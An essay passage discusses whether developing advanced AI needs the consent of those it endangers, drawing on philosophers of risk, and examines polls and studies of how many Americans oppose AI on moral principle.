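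McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that every imposed risk, however small, infringes a right. Driving can still be permissible, because he thinks enough good can outweigh a right. Similarly, a man who will die without a drug may take some from a neighbour who is away and has plenty, but not if the neighbour needs it to survive. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a certain harm of one unit. A small burden needs only a little good to justify it, but he allows that some burdens may be too great for any amount of good to justify.

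Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override, since a wish for toast would be enough to outweigh one. McCarthy also has to explain why a man may go for a Sunday drive that gives a bystander a one-in-a-million chance of death, but may not play Russian roulette on the bystander with a million-chamber gun for the same pleasure. His answer is that the roulette player intends to impose the risk, while the driver merely foresees it. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster has broken and who agrees to play low-risk roulette on a stranger in exchange for toast. This man only wants the toast, but his act is hardly better than the first roulette player's.

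Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, has accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth without their permission. The companies could answer that they do not want to endanger anyone and that AI could do great good. Smith's example suggests that not wanting to endanger anyone is a weak defence, because the same is true of the man with the broken toaster. The potential benefits are a stronger defence, because curing cancer is a much better reason to impose a risk on others than making toast.

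Smith's solution separates risk as probability from risk as normalcy. A gun that fires in a game of Russian roulette is working normally, but if a toaster burns down a house, something has malfunctioned or someone has been careless. On this view, AI resembles the gun if a catastrophe could follow from training that went exactly as the developers planned. People who fear that ordinary training methods may produce systems with goals nobody intended believe it could. Others expect a disaster to require some unusual failure, so they can think of AI as more like the toaster.

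### Compensation

People tolerate drivers partly because drivers carry insurance. Endörfer expects compensation to be very important in any compromise between banning useful activities and letting the victims bear the losses. An example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's "Imposing Risks", recounted in Zimmerman's *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), helps to explain why. Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She says that it was permissible to turn on the stove, but that she ought not to have caused the death. If both are true, someone can take a risk blamelessly and still have something to make up for.

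In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick gives three reasons why paying the victims may not be enough. One is that no payment can compensate for some injuries, so a rule that allows an act only if its victims are fully compensated would in effect forbid any act that caused such injuries.

Nozick's next reason is fear. A man who hears that someone broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think her lucky. If a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and will pay you $2,000 if I do", he will spend the month afraid. Even if the stranger pays everyone whose arm he breaks, nobody pays the people who were frightened but not hurt. Nozick thinks this gives the public an interest in forbidding such acts. He notes that the argument does not apply to acts that need the victim's prior consent, since a person who can refuse has no reason to be afraid.

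The remaining reason is that a payment that exactly covers the victim's loss leaves all the profit with the person who imposed it. If he had needed permission, the victim could have bargained for a share.

All three reasons apply to AI. If it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Many people are already worried about AI, and no company compensates them for it. If companies needed everyone's permission, people could ask for a share of the profits or stricter safety rules in return. Madeleine Hayenhjelm argues along similar lines in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to risk a harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. Under that principle, a gamble on extinction would be wrong at almost any odds, and research on dangerous viruses might be wrong too, even if it could prevent a pandemic.

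### Fair exchanges of risk

Requiring actual consent from everyone exposed to a risk would give each person a veto. Hansson observes that you could then forbid your neighbour to drive, and he could forbid you to heat your house with coal, until nobody could do anything. He proposes that people have a right not to have others impose risks on them unless certain conditions are met, and he tries one rule after another to find those conditions.

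| Nobody should face a risk unless ... | Problem |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit outweighs it | One person may bear the risk while another gets the benefit |
| a greater benefit to that same person outweighs it | A stranger's driving does me no good, so I could stop all traffic |
| that condition holds, or several people face the same risk in a system that benefits her overall | People cannot exchange one kind of risk for another |
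| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A protected class may gain a great deal while others do dangerous work for almost nothing |
| it belongs to an *equitable* social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | (Hansson's own proposal) |

Driving satisfies the last rule fairly well, because most people who face the danger from cars also travel in them or buy goods that arrive by road. AI development fits it less easily, because hardly anyone can expose the head of an AI company to a comparable danger in return. The exchange would have to come from the benefits. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and 63% thought that a massive concentration of wealth and power was a good reason not to. Both are relevant under Hansson's rule, since a company that shared its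 profits widely would have a better case than an equally safe one that kept them.

Hansson also notices that in disputes about nuclear power, supporters often stressed how small the risks were, while opponents questioned whether it was acceptable to risk a disaster at all. Ingrid and Paul might talk past each other in the same way.

His rule weakens the fourth premise, but it would permit AI that nobody had agreed to, provided AI were part of a fair system that left every person better off. Someone who still objected would be claiming a personal veto, and would need to explain why she should have one over AI but not over traffic. Her best answer is probably that a car crash kills few people and the rest can change the rules afterwards, whereas an AI disaster might leave nobody able to.

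### Judging before or after the outcome

Contractualists hold that an act is right if people could justify it to every individual it affects. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version, denies that many small benefits can together outweigh one person's grave loss. On his view, we should save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. Contractualism looks promising for people who object to AI, because each person's complaint matters under it. But contractualists disagree about whether a complaint depends on a person's prospects beforehand ("ex ante") or on what actually happens to her ("ex post").

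The philosopher Johann Frick supports the first view with an example that Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors act. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives every child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's prospects are

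first vaccine: 8

second vaccine: (0.999 × 10) + (0.001 × 0) = 9.99.

Frick would choose the second vaccine, because it is the better choice for each child. About a thousand children would die, but the doctors could tell every family that they did what was best for their child on the evidence. Contractualists who judge by the outcome would choose the first, because it is practically certain that at least one child would die from the second, and nobody would have as strong a complaint against the first.

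A similar choice could arise with AI. Ann is ill and rates her life at 8, while Ben is healthy and rates his at 9.9. If AI development continues, success would raise both to 10 and failure would kill them. At a 2% risk of failure, each can expect 9.8 if development continues. Ann gains 1.8 and Ben loses 0.1, so her complaint against a halt would be much stronger than his against the gamble. Frick's view would therefore favour going ahead despite Ben's refusal, which means that even a theory based on justifying acts to each person doesn't give each person a veto. Above a 10.5% risk, Ben's expected loss is larger than Ann's expected gain, and the balance shifts in his favour.

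Judging a risk by its outcome helps objectors less than they might hope. It rules out the second vaccine because some child is practically certain to die, but a 2% chance of extinction leaves a 98% chance of no victims. Contractualists who judge by outcomes then have to decide how much a merely possible complaint counts, and discounting it by its probability brings them close to Frick's position.

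Rüger criticises Frick's view with a story about 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will shoot either at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, slightly injuring each occupant and reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If we can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we should save her. If the glass is painted over, the expected value of each hostage's life is about 9.62 when the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 when he shoots at the others, so Frick's view recommends letting one person die. Rüger cannot see why painting over the glass should matter. His criticism applies less to extinction than to ordinary uses of AI, such as a diagnostic program that helps most patients a little but is sure to cause some unidentified patient's death.

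In the vaccine example, every child will die if the doctors do nothing, which also favours taking the risk. Bostrom compares superintelligence to surgery for a fatal condition on similar grounds, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something, but surgeons normally ask for the patient's consent first.

### Democratic authorisation

If unanimity is impossible, an elected government may be able to decide for everyone. Governments already set speed limits and license nuclear power stations, and people who voted against those governments still have to live with the results. AI companies could say that their work is legal and that legislators could stop it if voters wanted them to.

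Failing to forbid something is weak evidence that anyone has authorised it, especially when the technology develops faster than the law. The larger problem is that no electorate includes everyone at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If they approved superintelligence by 60% to 40% in a referendum, the decision would be far more legitimate than one by a company's board, but those who voted against it and almost everyone abroad would still not have agreed.

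Defeated minorities usually accept majority rule partly because they can try to reverse a decision at the next election. They could not reverse an extinction, which is a reason to require either more than a bare majority or agreement between governments before anyone risks causing one.

### Future people and the losses from a halt

Neither children alive today nor future people can consent to a risk. Parents can decide some matters for their children, but under medical ethics they may generally accept a serious risk only when the child stands to benefit. Future people do not have parents yet. A trustee could act for them, but would have to estimate what was good for them, so the decision would again depend on expected results.

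After extinction, those people would never exist, and it is hard to say that a developer wronged someone who was never born by failing to ask her permission. The consent objection fits better if people survive AI but live under a dictatorship it has made permanent. Even then, the dictatorship would affect which children were born, so its later subjects, like Robertson's cloned children, would not otherwise have existed. The interests of future generations may still be a strong reason for caution, but Ingrid can give that reason.

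A halt also affects people who have not agreed to it. Someone with an incurable disease might die waiting for a treatment that AI would have found, without having been asked about the delay. If consent is necessary whenever a decision may lead to deaths, neither continuing nor stopping seems permissible.

Most people who believe in rights would reply that endangering someone is worse than failing to help her. McCarthy's drug example supports this. The dying man may take a neighbour's spare medicine but not the dose that keeps the neighbour alive, and likewise a patient cannot demand that others risk their lives for her cure. The reply is less convincing if the patient wants to use AI herself and the law stops her, because the law then interferes with her as well as withholding help.

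Nozick's work suggests a compromise. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thought a state could stop people from enforcing their own rights when this would put others at great risk, but had to compensate the people it stopped. By analogy, a government that halted AI might owe something to the people whose work it stopped. It is less clear whether the government would owe patients anything, since it would not have forbidden them to do anything. It could still help them by paying for other medical research.

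### Evidence that people care about voluntariness

People seem to tolerate more danger when they choose it. The American engineer Chauncey Starr made the classic estimate of this difference in 1969, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He compared how often various activities killed people with how much benefit they brought, and assumed that society accepted the levels of risk it had settled on. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, that are roughly a thousand times greater than involuntary ones, such as electricity generation.

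The thousandfold figure depends heavily on the method of analysis, as Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen found when they reanalysed Starr's data in 1975. Starr also assumed that people accept the risks they live with, but they may not know about those risks or be able to reduce them. Voluntary activities differ from involuntary ones in ways other than consent, such as how much control people have. A skier can slow down, while someone who lives near a power station cannot control how it runs.

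In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how safe each ought to be. Participants thought most current risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption. They would accept more risk from more beneficial activities, and they set stricter standards for involuntary risks. But they also set stricter standards for risks that were unfamiliar or hard to control, and involuntary risks tended to have these qualities too. Participants saw nuclear power, for example, as involuntary, dreadful and potentially catastrophic.

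This makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to voluntariness. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, notes that risks to society as a whole, such as those from liquefied gas plants, tend to be involuntary, while individuals more often choose risks such as eating fatty food. Advanced AI has nearly every quality that lowered tolerance in 1978, so people may reject it for several of these reasons without thinking much about consent.

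### The Statement on Superintelligence

The demand for public agreement became prominent on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* came out. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. More than 71,000 people have since signed it. Early signatories included Russell, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

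The condition about the public matters most if the scientific one has been met. If researchers agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public still refused it, the prohibition would remain, so the statement does not treat the decision as purely technical. But "buy-in" is much weaker than individual consent, because it is a property of the public as a whole. The statement does not define how strong buy-in must be or whether it has to extend beyond one country. A supporter could also want buy-in for practical reasons, such as reducing unrest.

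Signatories emphasise different conditions. In the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Bengio says that the public needs a much stronger say in decisions about its future. Russell describes the statement only as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, although he has complained elsewhere about the lack of permission. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, appeals to consent most directly: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He adds that the institute did ask, although it surveyed 2,000 Americans rather than people worldwide.

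### What the poll measured

The institute released the Bryson Gillette survey alongside the statement. Pollsters interviewed respondents between 29 September and 5 October 2025, first describing "superhuman AI" to them as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed it, while 64% supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe.

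Another 64% figure concerns superhuman AI specifically. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides it into the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop such AI and the 34% who thought development should wait for confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The second group resembles Ingrid. The first might include Paul, but also anyone who doubts that superhuman AI could ever be safe. Neither answer refers to public agreement, so the poll supports the statement's condition about safety much more directly than its condition about buy-in.

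Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted from 100 the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Most respondents did want restrictions, but the 95% also includes people who were content to leave development to normal business processes. Bryson Gillette counted these people, along with the 5%, among the 16% who supported continued development of superhuman AI. A further 16% had ambiguous views.

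Some respondents may also have misread the questions. For superhuman AI, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop it, but 23% called it a bad one. Some of the 23% may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, and others may have meant that extinction would be bad. The ratings for the other risks, including the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology, were almost the same, so they do not show whether people were more worried about dying or about other people deciding their future.

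Answers about who should decide are more relevant to consent. Respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, with national regulators close behind, and put the companies fourth. They seem to want someone other than the developers in charge, but leaving the decision to scientists is not the same as asking everyone. A patient can reasonably want an expert doctor and still expect to be asked for consent before treatment.

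The poll did not ask for the highest chance of catastrophe people would accept, and it did not vary consent while holding the risk fixed. An experiment could vary consent by comparing a project approved in a referendum with an equally risky one approved by a company's board. It would also need a version in which scientists approved the project and nobody voted, because people may care less about giving their own permission than about whether someone they trust has checked the project.

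## How much opposition to AI ignores consequences

The superintelligence poll did not ask people whether they would still object if AI were safe and useful. Yoel Inbar, a psychologist who helped run the 2013 survey on GM food, has since studied that question with Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and others. Their paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only a minority of Americans opposed each use of AI it covered, but that most of these opponents said they would object regardless of the consequences. Simon Friis and James Riley, who studied AI at work, found that much of the resistance disappeared when people imagined better AI. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Inbar's team counted people, while Friis and Riley counted occupations.

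### Moral language in headlines

Moralization happens when people come to see a preference or practical concern as a matter of right and wrong. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 to test whether this had happened to AI. Journalists wrote about AI in moral terms slightly more often than they did about GM organisms or vaccines. Moral language about AI surged after companies launched major products such as ChatGPT and the picture generator DALL-E. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

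People also use moral language about consequences. A headline condemning a company for selling a dangerous chatbot to children is moral, but the objection is to the danger. ChatGPT's launch gave journalists much more conduct to judge, such as students handing in essays they had not written. The headlines therefore suggest that AI quickly became a moral topic, but they can't show how many people would object to it if it did no harm.

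### Opponents of particular uses

In the surveys, the researchers asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. Most opponents agreed with statements expressing consequence insensitivity, quantity insensitivity and universalism, the same three marks of a sacred value that the GM food researchers had looked for.

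An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which had two studies and covered four applications, reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of them: AI art, AI companionship and legal AI. Chatbots were evidently the exception, which matters because they are the closest of the four to the general-purpose systems that AI companies are competing to improve. Later versions, which added studies, report only that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits, without singling out any application.

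"Most" could mean anything from just over half of opponents to nearly all of them. The table shows what each end of that range implies for the whole public. The middle column uses 71%, the share of opponents who were categorical in the 2013 survey on GM food.

| Share of the public opposed to a use | Categorical, if just over half of opponents are | Categorical, if 71% of opponents are | Categorical, if all opponents are |
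|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| 44% | 22% | 31% | 44% |

A large minority may therefore be categorically opposed to the least popular use, while very few are categorically opposed to the most popular one. For chatbots, the share could be lower than one would infer from the table, because most opponents may not have been categorical.

### What "no matter how great the benefits" leaves out

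These estimates depend on people having understood the question, which critics of the GM food surveys doubted. AI raises some further difficulties.

An illustrator might object to AI art because companies trained their picture generators on other people's work without permission. This is a common complaint among people who write or draw for a living. According to Scientific American, many authors believe that AI companies have used their books in this way. The illustrator may well agree that AI art should be prohibited however great the benefits and small the risks, because her complaint is about neither. But she might have no objection left if a company paid for every picture it used, so a change in how companies behave could still win her over even though her answer is insensitive to consequences.

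AI companions raise a different problem. Their supposed benefit is that a lonely person feels loved, but someone who thinks false affection is bad for people will see that as the harm. She can hardly imagine a companion with great benefits and small risks, so she may say "prohibit it" because she rejects that premise.

Almost all the categorical opposition to GM food disappeared once researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it. The same checks might reduce the figures for AI just as sharply, or they might have less effect, because imagining a picture generator that harms nobody is probably easier than overcoming a lasting suspicion that a food is poisonous.

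### One factor behind many opinions

The researchers also argue that people have a general moral attitude to AI that shapes their views of its uses. They base this on a statistical result that is easy to misinterpret.

Suppose a teacher gives her class tests in algebra, geometry and statistics, and the pupils who do well in one usually do well in the others. A statistician could summarise the pattern with a single latent factor, a quantity nobody has measured directly but which would explain why the scores go together. She might call it mathematical ability, but the calculations would be the same if the factor were how much each pupil had slept.

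For AI, a model with one factor assumes that

opposition to a use = (loading × general attitude) + something specific to that use.

The loading measures how closely opposition to that use follows the general attitude. If the scores are standardised, the model predicts the correlation between opposition to any two uses by multiplying their loadings. For example, if the loadings are 0.8 for AI art and 0.7 for legal AI, the predicted correlation is 0.56. Researchers compare how well this model and more complicated ones reproduce all the correlations in the data.

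A single factor best fitted the answers about AI. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues take this to indicate "a generalized moral sentiment rather than domain-specific risk–benefit appraisals". It is plausible that people weren't judging each use by its own risks and benefits. If they were, someone's view of AI art should reveal little about her view of AI lawyers. But the result doesn't show that the general attitude is moral, since it could equally be a general belief that AI is harmful.

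Many Americans believe that AI does more harm than good. In a survey that Gallup (2026) ran with Bentley University, 39% said so, up from 31% a year earlier. Someone who believes this may expect AI art to impoverish artists, chatbots to mislead people, and legal tools to send innocent people to prison, and may oppose all three solely because of these consequences. A sample of people who differed only in how strongly they held such beliefs would also produce a single factor.

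Jungherr and colleagues found that people hardly distinguished between most military uses of AI, apart from fully autonomous killing. Among the attitudes they measured, the strongest predictor of support for these uses was the belief that AI benefits society. People therefore seem to have applied a general view of AI to unfamiliar cases, but that view was largely about its benefits.

Distrust of companies may also explain some opposition that appears to ignore consequences. *Conditional Values* (2026) describes research by Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway, who found that positive and negative attitudes to AI can coexist in the same person. Their later work linked positive attitudes to general trust and negative attitudes to distrust of corporations. Someone who distrusts AI companies has a reason to oppose all their products, and may say that no benefit would change her mind because she no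 longer believes the companies' promises.

The form of the questions could also strengthen the correlations. If people respond to the same awkward statements about every use of AI, those who misread them or tend to agree with whatever they are asked will do so each time, making their answers more consistent than their opinions.

Early versions of the paper took the single factor as support for the idea that moral attitudes come first and the reasons follow. Correlations between answers given in the same survey can't show which came first, and the claim no longer appears in the summaries of later versions. A better test would be to ask people how harmful they think AI is overall and then compare those who give the same answer. If their moral judgements of art, chatbots and legal tools were still correlated, belief in harm could not fully explain the correlation.

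### Reasons and rationalizations

The researchers found that people who moralized AI typically explained their views in practical language. The researchers suspect that these reasons are rationalizations that people come up with after they have already decided by intuition. Inzlicht gives the example of a colleague who refuses to use AI. She first says that it uses too much water. When shown that the amount is small, she objects that AI makes things up, and when told that it has become more accurate, she says that the struggle of doing the work is the point.

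The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people usually reach moral judgements by quick, emotional intuition and then look for reasons to defend them. In his experiments, people condemned harmless violations of taboos about food or sex even when they could not explain why. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* uses his theory to argue that AI ethicists treat too many developments as pressing moral problems.

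However, Haidt's stories were written to exclude any harm, and nobody can truthfully describe AI as it exists that way. People who say that AI makes mistakes or threatens jobs are describing things that happen or that experts seriously expect. In the GM food research, about 60% of categorical opponents also wrote only about harm and risk, and psychologists still disagree about whether to believe them.

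Changing reasons are also weak evidence of rationalization. A building inspector might condemn a house for its wiring, then point to the roof after the owner fixes the wiring, and then to the foundations. Each fault was enough to condemn the house, so she did not need to change her verdict when one was fixed. Inzlicht's colleague may similarly have had three reasons from the start. Her last answer could also have been her main one. If she values the struggle for its own sake but expects other people to find that sentimental, she could mention water first out of tact, without deceiving herself.

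Some moral objections to AI depend on what people know. A researcher who studies the psychology of art writes in Scientific American that the more people learn about the data, training and prompting behind AI art, the less comfortable they are with the ethics of making it. If their judgements came from a fixed intuition, learning these details should have made little difference. The same people might object less if they learned that artists had agreed to the training and been paid.

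Researchers could test the explanation directly by correcting a single belief and measuring opposition on a fine scale before and after. If water use is one of several real reasons, learning that AI uses little water should soften the colleague's opposition slightly, even though she still refuses to use AI. If it is only a rationalization, her opposition should not change.

### The follow-up experiment

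The researchers tested whether people who say they reject AI on principle still use it when it saves them trouble. They returned to participants from two of their surveys, 75 and 573 days later, and gave them a grading task in which using AI was to their advantage. Participants who had moralized AI more strongly used it less. A score one standard deviation higher in the earlier survey went with a 42% reduction in use.

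Someone one standard deviation above the average moralizes AI more than about 84% of people do. If the average person used AI 50 times, this person would use it 29 times. If each further standard deviation reduced use by the same proportion, someone two standard deviations above the average would use AI about a third as much as the average person (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34).

This is a large effect for a questionnaire answered months earlier, and much larger than the effects of aversion to playing God on charitable giving. Because the questionnaire came first, participants can't have condemned AI only to justify having just refused it. But the researchers could not assign people to moralize AI, so something else may explain both the scores and the behaviour. The most obvious possibility is doubt about whether AI works. Someone who thinks that AI grades essays badly will probably oppose several of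 its uses and also decline its help with grading, even if that help would have benefited her. People who rarely use AI may also be more suspicious of it and less practised in using it.

The experiment would be more persuasive if participants had first seen how accurate the AI was and stated how much they expected to gain from it. Researchers could then compare people who expected the same gain. If those who moralized AI still turned it down more often, they would be giving up that gain for their convictions.

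The 42% also doesn't show how many people refuse AI absolutely. Use might fall because more people reject it altogether, or because many people use it somewhat less. We would expect a person with a truly sacred value not to use AI at all, whereas someone who uses it for half of her grading has a strong preference, like many volunteers in Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment.

### Whether such convictions are reasonable

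In 2026 the researchers moved from describing what people think about AI to arguing about what they should think. In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) urges critics to stay in discussions about AI long enough to listen and be heard. Inzlicht, introducing the essay, calls AI "normal technology" and complains that otherwise smart people lose their minds when someone praises it.

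Readers asked Inzlicht whether moralizing is always wrong. He replied that people should do it as little as possible, and that when they do, their moral views should respond to evidence about consequences. He accepts that society also needs some duties that don't depend on results, but thinks they easily lead people astray, and gives the condemnation of homosexuality as an example. Oldemburgo de Mello seems less worried about moralizing. She argues that AI companies have money and lobbyists while their moral critics have little power, so inaccurate criticism is easy to dismiss. She wants the critics to stay engaged but get their facts right.

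One reader objected that her studies cannot show whether it is harder to keep critics in the discussion or to make companies behave responsibly. The objection is fair, because the studies measured only the public's attitudes. Any claim about who is delaying good policy also needs evidence about companies.

Inzlicht's standard also assumes much of what is in dispute. Most people would prohibit torture as entertainment however much the audience enjoyed it, and few would call them unreasonable for ignoring the benefits. Ignoring consequences therefore can't be a fault in itself. It is a fault only if benefits could justify the act, and opponents of AI art would have to argue that no benefit could justify AI art. Oldemburgo de Mello's later essay examines duty-based objections to AI in light of what we know about the technology and about how people come to moralize things. Inzlicht says her analysis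 criticizes him too.

A stronger objection concerns how people hold such convictions. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* explains that strong moral beliefs can give people the courage to resist injustice even when doing so harms them, but also make them less willing to look for information that might prove them wrong. A critic who is right that companies should not take artists' work may therefore go on repeating a mistaken figure about AI's water use. Repeating it can damage her reputation for accuracy, even though her principle does not depend on it.

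### Jobs that people would keep for humans

Friis and Riley asked people about automating jobs, first with existing AI and then with an imagined AI that was better and cheaper, instead of asking the "no matter" question. They collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations. According to their summary, reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), automation remained off limits for 12% of occupations because people found it morally repugnant.

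The public supported automating 58% of occupations with the imagined AI, and fewer than a third of the other 42% were off limits on principle. For the remaining 30% of all occupations, people seem to have had reservations that neither better performance nor lower cost removed, but that fell short of rejecting automation on principle. They may have been thinking of unemployment, or may have doubted that AI would ever do the work well.

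Friis and Riley developed a scale from 1 to 7 to measure repugnance. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the scale measures the perception that using AI for something is inherently wrong, whatever the benefits, and draws on concerns about human dignity, betrayal and categorical prohibition. The table gives scores from both ends.

| Most repugnant | Score | Least repugnant | Score |
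|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Each occupation received about 25 ratings on average, so the order within each half of the table means little. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which is typical for a seven-point scale, each average would have a margin of error of roughly 0.7. But the gap of more than three points between clergy and file clerks is far too large to be due to chance.

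A high score can reflect several objections. A machine that hears confessions may seem to lack whatever gives a priest his authority, while one that looks after children may seem unable to love them. People may want a human judge because a human can be held responsible for the decision. A robot sprinter would wrong nobody, but it would not serve the purpose of a race, which is to find out what people can do. Some respondents may therefore have given high scores to uses they found absurd rather than immoral.

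Friis and Riley use the term "moral friction zones" for jobs that AI could do but that people do not want it to do, such as school psychologist and fraud examiner. In other jobs, including cashier and conveyor operator, people would accept AI before it is good enough. The occupations that met resistance tend to pay more and to employ a larger share of White people and women. Friis and Riley conclude that public resistance may reinforce economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between men and women. Someone who wants therapists to be human probably has not considered these effects, and might reconsider if her objection depends at all on consequences.

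The 12% is a share of occupations and doesn't directly measure how many people are categorical opponents. A job's average rating could put it off limits because a few people found the idea outrageous or because nearly everyone found it rather distasteful. Averaging also hides people who reject AI in every job, since their ratings are combined with those of people who would accept it almost anywhere.

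For the same reason, the wide range of scores is compatible with a single factor. Suppose three people rate AI file clerks, judges and priests for repugnance. The first gives 1, 4 and 5, the second 2, 5 and 6, and the third 3, 6 and 7. Their answers about any one job perfectly predict who will object most to the others, so a single factor, such as a general attitude to AI, can explain who objects more. But it doesn't explain why all three find an AI priest much worse than an AI clerk.

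The details of a use also matter to individuals. Eriksson and colleagues found that their five qualities, including risk and benefit, predicted each person's judgements of uses that the researchers had left out when fitting the model. The qualities would not have predicted these judgements if people had judged every use by how they felt about AI in general.

### Looking for people who never switch

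No one seems to have directly replicated the moralization paper yet, but Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment that could answer some of the same questions with less ambiguous wording. They planned to recruit about 1,500 American adults in May 2026. Each would read about either autonomous weapons or AI judges that either worked alone or needed a human who could authorise or override each decision.

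Participants first choose between human decision-making and the AI system when the two produce equal results. Those who refuse the AI are then told that it is 1% better, 5% better and so on up to 30%. Anyone still refusing is offered improvements of up to 100%. Participants make these choices separately for performance, equal treatment and cost. People who reject the AI at every level on every measure are called "never-switchers".

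Asking about specific improvements is better than asking about benefits "no matter how great". A participant who would accept an AI judge that was 20% better at protecting the public has shown that her objection depends on consequences, even if she would have agreed with a general statement rejecting AI whatever its benefits. But a participant who rejects AI at every level of improvement may still be a consequentialist who doesn't believe the promised improvement, or who fears that an army of reliable robots would make wars more common. Chan and Kurtis also ask about such fears, including the risk of escalation, so they may be able to separate some of these people from those who object on principle.

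The researchers also run a test with real money. They set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against the AI system in question, such as Stop Killer Robots. A participant can leave the donation unchanged and earn a $0.75 bonus, change it by $50 and earn $0.50, or double or cancel it and earn nothing. After the study, the researchers carry out one randomly chosen participant's decision. Participants who double the donation make a small sacrifice for their view, but this does not show that the view is absolute, because someone who thinks autonomous weapons are merely dangerous has just as good a reason to double it.

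The comparison between systems with and without human oversight may be the most useful part. If far fewer people refuse AI judges when a human can overrule them, the objection is probably about control or responsibility. If just as many refuse, they may object to any machine taking part in such decisions.

### The size of the categorical minority

Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* gives another indication of how many Americans might be categorical opponents of AI. In the survey it describes, conducted from 28 February to 6 March 2025, 1,000 adults rated how moral AI as a whole is on a scale from 1 (extremely immoral) to 7 (extremely moral).

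| Rating | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 1 (extremely immoral) | 8.1% |
| 2 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 | 38.7% |
| 5 | 14.9% |
| 6 | 5.8% |
| 7 (extremely moral) | 4.8% |

About 36% leaned towards immoral and 25% towards moral, while 39% chose the middle. People could choose the middle because they think AI is not a moral matter, or because they think it does equal amounts of good and evil. The question is also vague, since it might be about how AI systems behave, how people use them or whether companies should have built them.

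More than half of the 36% chose 3, the mildest answer on that side, so they can't all be counted as moral opponents of AI, let alone categorical ones. People who reject AI whatever its benefits would more likely choose 1 or 2, which together account for 17%. Even some of those who called AI extremely immoral may have been thinking of its effects, such as fraud or job losses, and would change their minds if those effects changed.

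The 26.5% of Americans who called creating AI wrong regardless of its benefits come closer to being categorical opponents, but that figure is probably too high because the question didn't rule out objections based on risk.

Categorical opponents of AI as a whole therefore seem to make up less than a quarter of Americans and may be closer to one in ten. The lower figure is a guess based on how many people choose the most extreme answers, and careful screening could reduce it further. The share who categorically oppose particular uses varies much more, from a few per cent to perhaps a third. Inzlicht himself stresses that people who moralize AI are a minority, however loud they are and however much media coverage they get.

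Most opponents of a use of AI can be categorical even when categorical opponents are a small part of the public. If 20% of people oppose a use and 60% of those are categorical, then most opponents ignore consequences, but they make up only 12% of the public. The other 88% either accept the use or might be persuaded. A company that wants customers can concentrate on the 88%, but a government deciding whether to permit the use also has to take account of the 12%.

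### Uses of AI and the demand for a halt

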